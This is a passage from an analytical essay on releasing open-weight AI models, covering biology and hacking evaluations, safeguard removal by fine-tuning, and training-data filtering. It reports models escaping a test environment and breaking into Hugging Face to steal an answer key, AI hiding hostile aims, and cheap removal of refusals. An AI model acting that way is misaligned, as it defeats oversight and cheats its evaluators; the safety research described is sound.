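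Having such a model would not be enough to match Anthropic's pace. By Redwood Research's formula, a group with a tenth of a leading company's computing power for experiments makes algorithmic progress at about 35% of the company's rate. AI would have to make the group's researchers six to seven times faster just to match the company working without AI. danielms (2026) makes a similar point about computing power in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* and wants governments to stop frontier development instead of banning open weights. danielms works for a company that serves open-weight models, but the point about computing power is sound.

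It applies less to governments and large companies that have plenty of chips but a mediocre model. Greenblatt's first point matters most for them, because they could download a better model and speed up their own research straight away.

There is less evidence about autonomous replication. The break-in at Hugging Face involved part of what replication would take, but it doesn't show that a model could support itself for months while people tried to shut it down. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* doubts that this would be the main danger anyway. Its author thinks rogue models would gain little power by spreading across the internet, and worries more about AI systems that influential institutions have chosen to use.

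So the open-weight models of December 2026 have probably not passed either point, but they may pass the first within months. Greenblatt's 2025 argument supports a 2027 release only if his conditions still hold. Even past that point, he was unsure campaigning would be worthwhile, because he guessed that large companies and governments would no longer want to publish such models.

### Alexander's case for waiting

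In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that open weights probably can't last and that people worried about AI takeover should let this become clear by itself. His argument doesn't depend on open weights reducing the risk of takeover.

He argues that people resist even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster, but that after a first, smaller disaster, which he calls a foreshock, they demand action and often overreact. He gives the attacks of 11 September 2001, Covid and the Hugging Face incident as examples. He thinks campaigning for early action uses up goodwill and usually fails, so he would do it only where acting after the foreshock would be too late.

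A very intelligent AI with hostile aims would hide them until it was ready to win, so there might be no smaller incident to warn people before a takeover. The research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

Alexander expects criminals to do billions of dollars of damage by hacking with open-weight models, and governments to then step in. He finds bioterrorism more frightening but expects a similar course. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by people not working for a state is zero. He thinks AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, and that the government would panic and ban everything once an AI-assisted anthrax attack had killed two people instead of one.

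He doesn't think open weights add much to the risk of takeover. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably share human aims, so the leading companies' models are dangerous too. If those companies solve the problem, he expects them to have about six months to warn people and prepare defences before open models catch up. In 2016 he objected to OpenAI's plan to be open, because people then assumed that anyone with the right algorithm could build frontier AI. Now that training takes enormous computing power, most people who download a model can use it but not improve on it.

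Alexander also thinks open weights are worth protecting because an open-weight model can belong to its user, whereas a company can change the rules of a closed one. He would still support good policies that happened to restrict open weights, as long as their supporters admitted the restriction.

### How much the lead of closed models protects

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, relies even more on closed models staying ahead. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026) quotes his view that in 2028 a minor laboratory might publish a model as good as the best of early 2027. He thinks far more advanced AI could by then find and stop any terrorists who used it.

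The essay objects that this would require the United States to monitor people who run open models all over the world, which other countries would not accept. It also argues that closed models are probably not far enough ahead of open ones. When the essay appeared in February, AI could already give some help with biological weapons, but the advanced AI that was supposed to stop the terrorists did not exist.

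The lead in months has shrunk since then, although each month may now bring more AI progress. If progress has doubled in speed, two months now bring as much as four did before. But defences that depend on people, such as building vaccine factories or passing laws, don't speed up at the same rate, so a two-month warning still leaves only two months to put them in place.

*Some thoughts on open-source AI* argues that open models should ideally trail closed ones by a year or two. As a fallback, it proposes that if open models seem likely to catch up, the law should require a delay before anyone publishes the weights, during which defenders could use the model to prepare. Open models are now close enough to closed ones for that proposal to matter.

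### Whether a warning would come in time

Alexander says the best counterargument to his view is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the time AI makes one twice as deadly and the time it makes one a thousand times as deadly. The first attack would then be a catastrophe. He replies that AI should make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking would alarm people anyway.

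Bioterrorists are rare, which makes an attack less likely, but also a warning. Suppose open models take a year to go from the lower level to the higher one. If somebody attempts a serious attack once every two years on average, the chance that nobody tries during that year is 61%. With two attempts a year, the chance falls to about 14%. These rates are invented, but Alexander's argument depends on attempts being fairly common before they become very deadly.

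Investigators would also have to notice that AI had helped. An attacker who ran a model at home would leave no records with a company, and if the attack killed one or two people, the police might never find out.

A ban after the first attack would not remove the models already published, and the strongest of those might be far more dangerous than the one the attacker used. Alexander's comparison with other disasters is weak on this point, because the government could lock the cockpit doors of every airliner after the attacks of 2001, but nobody can collect every copy of a published model.

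The Hugging Face incident is a partial test of Alexander's theory. It prompted Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill, but that bill exempts open weights and was far from becoming law in the autumn. According to Mowshowitz, when reporters asked Altman soon after the incident whether it had come up in his meetings in Congress, he said "not really". The reaction was slower and narrower than one would expect from Alexander's theory, but the incident involved closed models and no deaths, and a fatal attack with an open model might well provoke more.

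His argument is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology. There are many hackers, the damage usually shows quickly, and society can recover from most attacks. A pandemic could kill millions before any new law took effect.

### Setting a precedent early

Another reason to fight now is that a campaign over a less dangerous model could establish the practice of withholding dangerous weights before it becomes essential. Companies that have published every model for years, and customers who have built businesses on those models, will resist a sudden stop.

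Greenblatt was not persuaded, arguing that campaigners would be starting a large fight over a demand they only half believed in, for a doubtful and rather small victory. If the release was beneficial, they would also have to mislead people about it or admit that it was not the one they feared. A commenter answered that some people should still call such releases a terrible idea in advance, so that others would trust them after something went wrong. But warnings that come too early can also make people trust them less.

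The case for setting a precedent is stronger now than when Greenblatt rejected it. In June 2025, the thresholds at which he would change his position seemed some way off, but a company's internal models have since very probably passed one of them. If open models pass it too in 2027, campaigners who wait until then will have very little time. A more modest step would be to ask each developer to say now which results would make it stop publishing weights. That would prepare for the later decision without anyone having to claim that today's models are too dangerous.

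### Accepting deaths for an uncertain gain

Both arguments require accepting that some people may die whom an earlier restriction could have saved. Alexander admits that this sounds callous. The victims of an attack would not have agreed to this tradeoff, and in Greenblatt's view the benefit might not exist.

Another worry is that this kind of reasoning could justify too much. If lowering the risk of extinction by one in 80,000 can make up for 100,000 deaths, almost any company could excuse a harmful act by claiming an unmeasurable benefit of that size. Greenblatt partly guards against this by calling such a release by a company "a unilateral and aggressive action". He thinks the decision would be different if an impartial and legitimate body made it, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly.

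The objection is weaker against somebody who only declines to campaign, because that person has not published anything and may think the effort would fail. But on Greenblatt's estimate, even a campaign with a 1% chance of keeping such models closed for a year would save 1,000 lives in expectation. To do as much good by working on takeover instead, the same people would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by one in 8 million, which they might easily do but could never confirm.

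## How much open weights help attackers and defenders

Greenblatt had to guess how many people open-weight models might kill, because nobody can measure that directly. Researchers can measure some of the inputs to that guess, such as whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory or can break into a practice network by itself. Several testers have now measured how well the strongest open-weight models can hack. There is less evidence on biology, and most of it concerns closed models.

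### Biology tests with people

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each tested whether people could plan a biological attack better with a language model than with the internet alone. Neither found a statistically significant difference, but the models they tested are long obsolete.

Later models contain far more knowledge. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, which require know-how that people usually learn by working in a lab. Expert virologists who answered questions from their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

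*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) looked at whether untrained people can use this knowledge. On written biology problems, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

Written problems leave out the hard part, getting experiments with living material to work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, therefore tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned each person to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone, and set tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five people) in the internet-only group.

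The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, and a value below 1 would mean that AI hindered people. Given these results, a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

This supports the case for openness for models of that generation, because it shows that a model can outscore virologists on a written test and still not enable many beginners to complete the practical work. But more capable models have since become free to download. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive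 biology questions than those of American models.

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial in which novices used a current open-weight model with its refusals removed. Such a trial would be more informative to both sides than any of the studies above. Until someone runs one, anyone who says that today's open models could or couldn't guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus is extrapolating.

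### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published it in August 2025. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, for which they also let it browse the web, and on hacking exercises that involve breaking into a practice system.

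They then compared the altered model with closed and open ones. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas, but the gap in biology was small. According to Zhang, the larger gpt-oss model came 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, both already free to download, scored about as well. The best models, open and closed, were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

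Zhang writes that OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add new biological capabilities. Wallace and colleagues make the milder claim that gpt-oss might slightly increase open models' biological capabilities but would not substantially advance them.

The comparison with R1 and Kimi K2 supports OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss under the marginal-risk test, because withholding it would have denied an attacker very little. But open models had almost caught up with closed ones in this part of biology by the summer of 2025, according to the same figures. OpenAI says it could publish safely because even its closed model was still below the danger threshold. A developer could not give that reason if its open model came within 1.2 points of a closed model above the threshold.

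The test is limited as evidence because OpenAI was judging its own product and measured answers to questions, which the laboratory trial suggests are a poor guide to what a novice can do. Still, few developers have attacked their own models this hard before releasing them.

### The government assessment of Kimi K3

Hacking is easier to test, because a tester can build a network, let the model attack it and see how far the model gets. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British and American governments' testing bodies released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which used two tests.

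The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is told about a flaw and must write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The model gets credit for intermediate stages, and the last stage is being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

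The second test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it six and seven times.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody has given it a way in. The practice network was easier to attack than a real one because no staff or software actively defended it, setting off alarms had no consequences for the attacker, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it.

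One success in ten is also a very rough measurement. The true rate could plausibly be below 1% or above 40%. If it were 10%, an attacker who tried 20 similar networks would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one. An unreliable model can therefore still be useful to a criminal who doesn't care which company he robs. It would be much less useful against one particular target, where each failure might alert the defenders.

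Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models, which seems to support those who want open models left alone, but the testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might well prefer a weaker model that never refuses to a stronger one that usually does.

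### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Three weeks later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3. The company had deliberately trained it to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.AI's own tests, it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it came behind only those two models. Z.AI published the weights after two weeks of testing with security partners.

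Anthropic responded on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which reported that the model could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, that spring. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the score as 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. They judged that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, and added that defenders could benefit too.

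Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with Z.AI, so it gains if customers or governments see Z.AI's models as dangerous. It also chose the techniques that failed against its own products. But other testers have checked parts of the report. CAISI published its own assessment twelve days earlier and, as Fasano and colleagues note, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

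In another test, the security firm Irregular gave the published version of GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios based on real incidents, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that it still trails the leading models. Irregular isn't wholly independent of the closed-model companies either, since OpenAI lists it among its external testing partners.

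Irregular also found a reason to be more careful with all these scores. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that the testers had planted in publicly available code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, remembering the original code had helped the model. It often output remembered code even when the testers told it not to. A model can spot a planted flaw by comparing the code with the original it remembers, but that wouldn't help it find an unknown flaw in a program it had never seen. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models. Z.AI's CyberGym score may be inflated for a similar reason, because that test uses known flaws. The thirteen attack scenarios depend less on memory, since the model has to work its way through a network.

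The evidence supports the main claim in Anthropic's report, that anybody can now download a model that carries out some fairly complex attacks, but the comparison with Claude's safeguards relies on Anthropic's own account.

GLM-5.3's size matters for the argument over release because far more criminals can afford the chips to run it than can afford those for Kimi K3. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3. Compressed to half a byte each, they take up 160 gigabytes, so the model would fit on two Nvidia chips, while Kimi K3 needs ten or more of the same chips.

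The other is how Z.AI made it. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another well-equipped team could in principle have made the same improvement without telling anyone. This is good evidence that a published model can become more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it, which is one premise of the case for withholding weights. However, the improvement took skill and chips that most attackers don't have.

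### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from an attack by closed models. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had loosened their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how they used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers, stole login credentials and reached the main database, where they read the answer key. Bloomberg reported that this took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks.

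After Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, its security team turned to Claude Opus and Fable to help reconstruct what had happened from a large volume of records. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and that worked. Running it there also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records to another company.

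The team advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident (quoted in Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, saying the incident proved that AI safety would be solved in the open, with "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Fortune (2026) quoted his statement, which he made for OpenAI's blog post about the incident.

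Delangue's company hosts open models, so he has as much commercial interest in this conclusion as Anthropic has in the opposite one. But his staff's experience supports a good part of it. Refusals can stop a defender during an emergency, when there is no time to argue with a vendor, even if they barely slow a determined criminal. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that OpenAI had loosened the same kind of safeguard for its test that later hindered the defenders.

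GLM-5.2 was enough for the defenders even though it was well below the frontier at hacking, so the incident doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the most dangerous models. Reading records of an attack is also a different skill from carrying one out, so a developer might be able to publish a model that is good at analyzing attacks but mediocre at carrying them out.

Closed-model companies could also fix much of the problem themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic already let organisations register to use their strongest hacking models. If Hugging Face had registered in advance with a company whose model would do the work, its staff might not have needed GLM-5.2. But they would have had to send the attack records to that company, which can be a serious obstacle for a hospital or a bank. And a small firm that has never thought about registering will only learn that it needed to when it is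 attacked.

Keeping the weights private had not made OpenAI's models safe. OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test at Irregular had also let models reach the public internet.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Open models could help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because once a defender fixes a flaw, no attacker can exploit it. Software companies can search their source code for flaws before they release a product, while attackers usually have to work without the source code. If both sides have the same model and defenders use it first, attackers should have fewer and fewer flaws left to exploit.

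The obstacle for defenders is repairing the flaws that models find. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.AI's list of flaws found by GLM-5.3 had 2,436 entries by 18 August, of which 53 had been made public, noze reports. Some of the rest were probably still unrepaired, since finders normally keep a flaw secret until it is fixed. About ten days later, anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the same flaws.

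A repair also does nothing until people install it. In a made-up example, 80,000 servers run a faulty program, and each month half of those still exposed install the update. After three months, 10,000 servers are still open to attack. In practice, large organisations often take months to update, and some equipment, such as old hospital machines, never gets updates at all. Meanwhile, attackers can study the update to find the flaw, then use a model that can write exploits from a description of a flaw, which is what ExploitBench tests, to write one.

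Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to guard all of them. Defenders also can't let an AI tool that is wrong one time in fifty change a power station's software, whereas an attacker whose tool fails can try again. Zhang cites early polling of experts that suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

On hacking, the side that wants to withhold weights has a fairly strong case for delaying their release but a weak one for never releasing them. Defenders gain a great deal from getting a model first. Those with access to Mythos Preview had about four months to use it before GLM-5.3's weights came out, and Z.AI's partners had GLM-5.3 itself for two weeks before then. Once defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities a model can find, publishing its weights does much less harm and lets small organisations check their own systems.

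### Why pandemics are different

People can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched. After Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, companies designed vaccines within days or weeks, but regulators in Europe and America didn't authorise the first ones until December. Most of those eleven months went on trials and manufacturing, and more than a million people died in the meantime. Better AI could shorten the design stage, which was already short, but it can do less to speed up trials and manufacturing.

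Some defences can be prepared in advance, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiles of masks and better ventilation. Governments and companies have to physically build and pay for these, and publishing a model won't complete them.

Defenders also need open weights less in biology. In hacking, every business with a website is a defender, so a company that sells a closed model can't easily vet them all. The people who develop vaccines, track outbreaks or screen DNA orders work for a limited number of known organisations, and a developer could give them access to a model without publishing the weights. This would leave out some good researchers, especially in poorer countries, but attackers have the greatest need for a model they can use without being vetted.

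The argument that openness favours defenders therefore doesn't carry over from software to pandemics. On pandemics, supporters of open weights have a better argument in the laboratory trial, which suggests that models had not yet helped attackers much. That argument would fail if a new trial showed a large benefit to novices, whereas the software argument would still hold for quite capable models.

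### Misuse so far

The clearest documented harm from open models is that people use open image models to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. This harm is serious, but it provides little evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

Criminals also use AI to write malicious software. Threat analysts told Axios in June 2026 that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs they had seen in real use were not very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). GLM-5.3 is much better than the models available then. But Lambert pointed out on 6 October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

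The lack of visible damage after a month weakens the argument that open weights help attackers a little, because some people had expected such damage quickly. But criminals may need more than a month to adopt a new tool, and victims often take several months to discover a break-in. They may still be unable to tell which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face's staff wrote their first account of their break-in, they did not know whether the model was closed or open, and they found out because OpenAI came forward.

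Published cases of misuse tend to involve closed models, because their developers have records to check. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic could describe the campaign because the group had used Anthropic's own service. Counting such reports would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, partly because misuse of closed models is more likely to be noticed.

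The weight of Lambert's observation depends on how likely the public would be to hear of an attack. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 would be used in a serious attack in its first month, and a 30% chance that the public would hear of the attack and the model's part in it if one happened. Hearing nothing should lower the estimate of an attack from 50% to about 41%. If the chance of hearing were 90%, the estimate would fall to about 9%. Lambert's observation is therefore stronger evidence about very destructive attacks, which are hard to hide, than about theft or spying.

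There is no publicly known biological attack in which an open-weight model helped. This is weaker evidence than the lack of public reports about hacking, because so few people attempt biological attacks.

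## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

If a developer could publish weights with safeguards that nobody could remove, much of the case for withholding dangerous models would disappear. Nobody has built such safeguards. Some newer methods make a dangerous ability harder to restore, but they work better for biology than for hacking.

### Why refusals come off easily

A language model learns most of what it knows, including about viruses, explosives and attacks on computers, in the first and longest stage of training. The developer later fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests, using far fewer examples. Fine-tuning changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, and a little more training can undo the change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper"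 around the model's abilities.

CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, points out that the knowledge in a model is separate from what the model will tell a terrorist. A model that can reason like a chemist with a doctorate will contain knowledge of explosives, whether or not it will answer questions about them.

In 2023, Lermen and others undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, then Meta's largest chat model, with less than $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites this experiment and several others with similar results.

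Newer models have not resisted tampering much better. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. For every model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74 while lowering the model's result on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the results could include models that agree to every request but are too damaged to give useful help.

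Most people who want a model without refusals can use one that already exists. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable their safeguards are already in circulation. Some strong models also refuse few requests to begin with, as the CAISI tests of Kimi K3 showed.

### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make a model's refusals harder to remove. They might simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, so that the model learns to withstand it, or scramble the internal signals the model produces when it deals with a harmful subject.

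Developers often report that these defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other people test the defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has read a small batch of text. This may be partly because developers train a model against a narrow range of attacks, while outsiders can try others. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable or less fluent.

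Five of the 21 models in TamperBench had defences of this kind, and all five failed against at least one attack. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only add to the work required. At present it adds very little, since even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

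O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea that a model can't provide information it never learned. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats.

The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of all documents. The milder version used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on tests unrelated to biology.

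O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge of biological threats with an existing multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless, but knowing the answers tends to go with dangerous knowledge. Because a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone and added a version in which the model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

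The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less of that knowledge than the ordinary model. Their resistance to fine-tuning was more than ten times that of the best earlier defences.

The resistance is still modest. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, which costs roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to do a hundred steps could do thousands more for very little money. They think collecting good training material would be harder for an attacker, because the test and data they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. Nobody has established how much of an obstacle this is. Much of the relevant text is published science, so the main difficulty may be knowing which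 parts matter, which a novice would struggle to judge.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user provides. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A further safeguard prevented this, but combining the passages with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. It adds little if a person can find and understand the right paper alone. But Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and the same may be true of models. A model that lacks knowledge of virology might then be of little help, even with a search engine. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test is probably the most important missing experiment on filtering.

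The results of filtering also vary by subject. It seems to work for whole fields of science, but less well for narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's staff found one version of it ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering has also done little to change a model's general tendencies, such as whether it produces abusive text or tries to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost anything.

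### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. To serve them, a developer would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get both models from one training run. Most of the researchers work at AE Studio, with co-authors from Anthropic. Amodei called this research promising in July.

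They added small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, a model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Training on a virology paper always updated the virology module, but updated the rest of the network only half the time. Training on ordinary text always updated the rest of the network, and a fifth of the time they switched on one random module, so that the network would work with or without the modules.

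Deleting the virology module after training removed most of what the model had learned specifically about virology. The resulting model was close to one trained on filtered data. Producing five versions by filtering would have taken five training runs instead of one.

The modules also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, a serious problem in practice because no filter catches every document. Roland and colleagues left half the training text unlabelled and measured how well each model predicted text on the subjects it was meant to lack. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. A module that has specialised in virology apparently absorbs much of the unlabelled virology text too.

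The remaining sixty per cent is less than it may sound, because much of a small model's skill at predicting a virology paper is just skill at predicting English, which it keeps. The gap between the full and reduced models widened as Roland and colleagues went from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is encouraging. But they measured prediction, which may overstate or understate a model's ability to help someone in a laboratory.

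They also tested the reduced models against a much weaker attacker than the filtered models faced in *Deep Ignorance*. Their fine-tuning used about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer. Kimi K3 is 560 times the size of their largest model. They have also not yet examined whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move hazardous knowledge out of models that companies have already trained. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, a common design in which many smaller networks, called experts, share the work. The developer adds new experts, trains the model so that the hazardous knowledge gathers in them, and deletes them before release. Some of that knowledge remains in the rest of the model, so the method relies on a light round of unlearning (training meant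 to suppress particular knowledge) to deal with it. Fine-tuning has usually reversed unlearning quickly, so the method's value depends on how little hazardous knowledge remains after the new experts are deleted.

Removable parts would not satisfy everyone who supports open weights. The developer would keep the complete model and decide who else could use it, while the public got the reduced one. This seems a minor drawback if the missing part covers virology, but removing hacking ability would give the developer and its chosen partners a lasting advantage over everyone else, which people who want to disperse power are trying to avoid.

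### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for its commercial model Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin (2026) reports the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

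| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The filtering succeeded by Moonshot's own standard. The unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, but the released version did not. An attacker who wants the strongest free model on this test would choose DeepSeek's, so the release adds little marginal risk on this measure.

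The filtering did much less to make the model safe. It doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and solves well over twice as many tasks.

One explanation is that the filtering came late. Kimi's launch post describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more training, so the new model started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had. The other explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A model that good at understanding and changing software will be fairly good at finding ways to break it, whatever its developer filters out. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

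The comparison also doesn't show how easily someone could restore the missing 9.5 points by fine-tuning. Kimi K3's weights are public too, so a well-equipped team could train it further on the material Moonshot left out.

### A research agenda that several sides share

Casper and colleagues published a list of 16 unsolved technical problems in September 2025 and a journal version in March 2026. The journal version has 22 authors, who disagree about a good deal. Hendrycks wants to prohibit some releases, while Bommasani wants evidence of marginal risk first. The authors also include Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and staff of Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute.

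| Group of problems | An open question | What researchers had found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Can a model work out dangerous facts from harmless text? | Models can infer a surprising amount from scattered information |
| Resistant training | Can a model resist using harmful information that a user supplies? | Some defences work, but not after fine-tuning |
| Tests under tampering | Which attacks must a worst-case test include? | Most research covers fine-tuning and neglects other changes |
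| Staged release | Can a developer publish most of a model and keep the rest on its servers? | Attackers can easily rebuild small hidden parts |
| Tracing models | How has somebody altered a published model? | Weights alone can reveal which models descend from which |

Some ideas for staged release are far from practical. A developer could in principle publish an encrypted model that runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. Nobody could run such a model without the developer, so it would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

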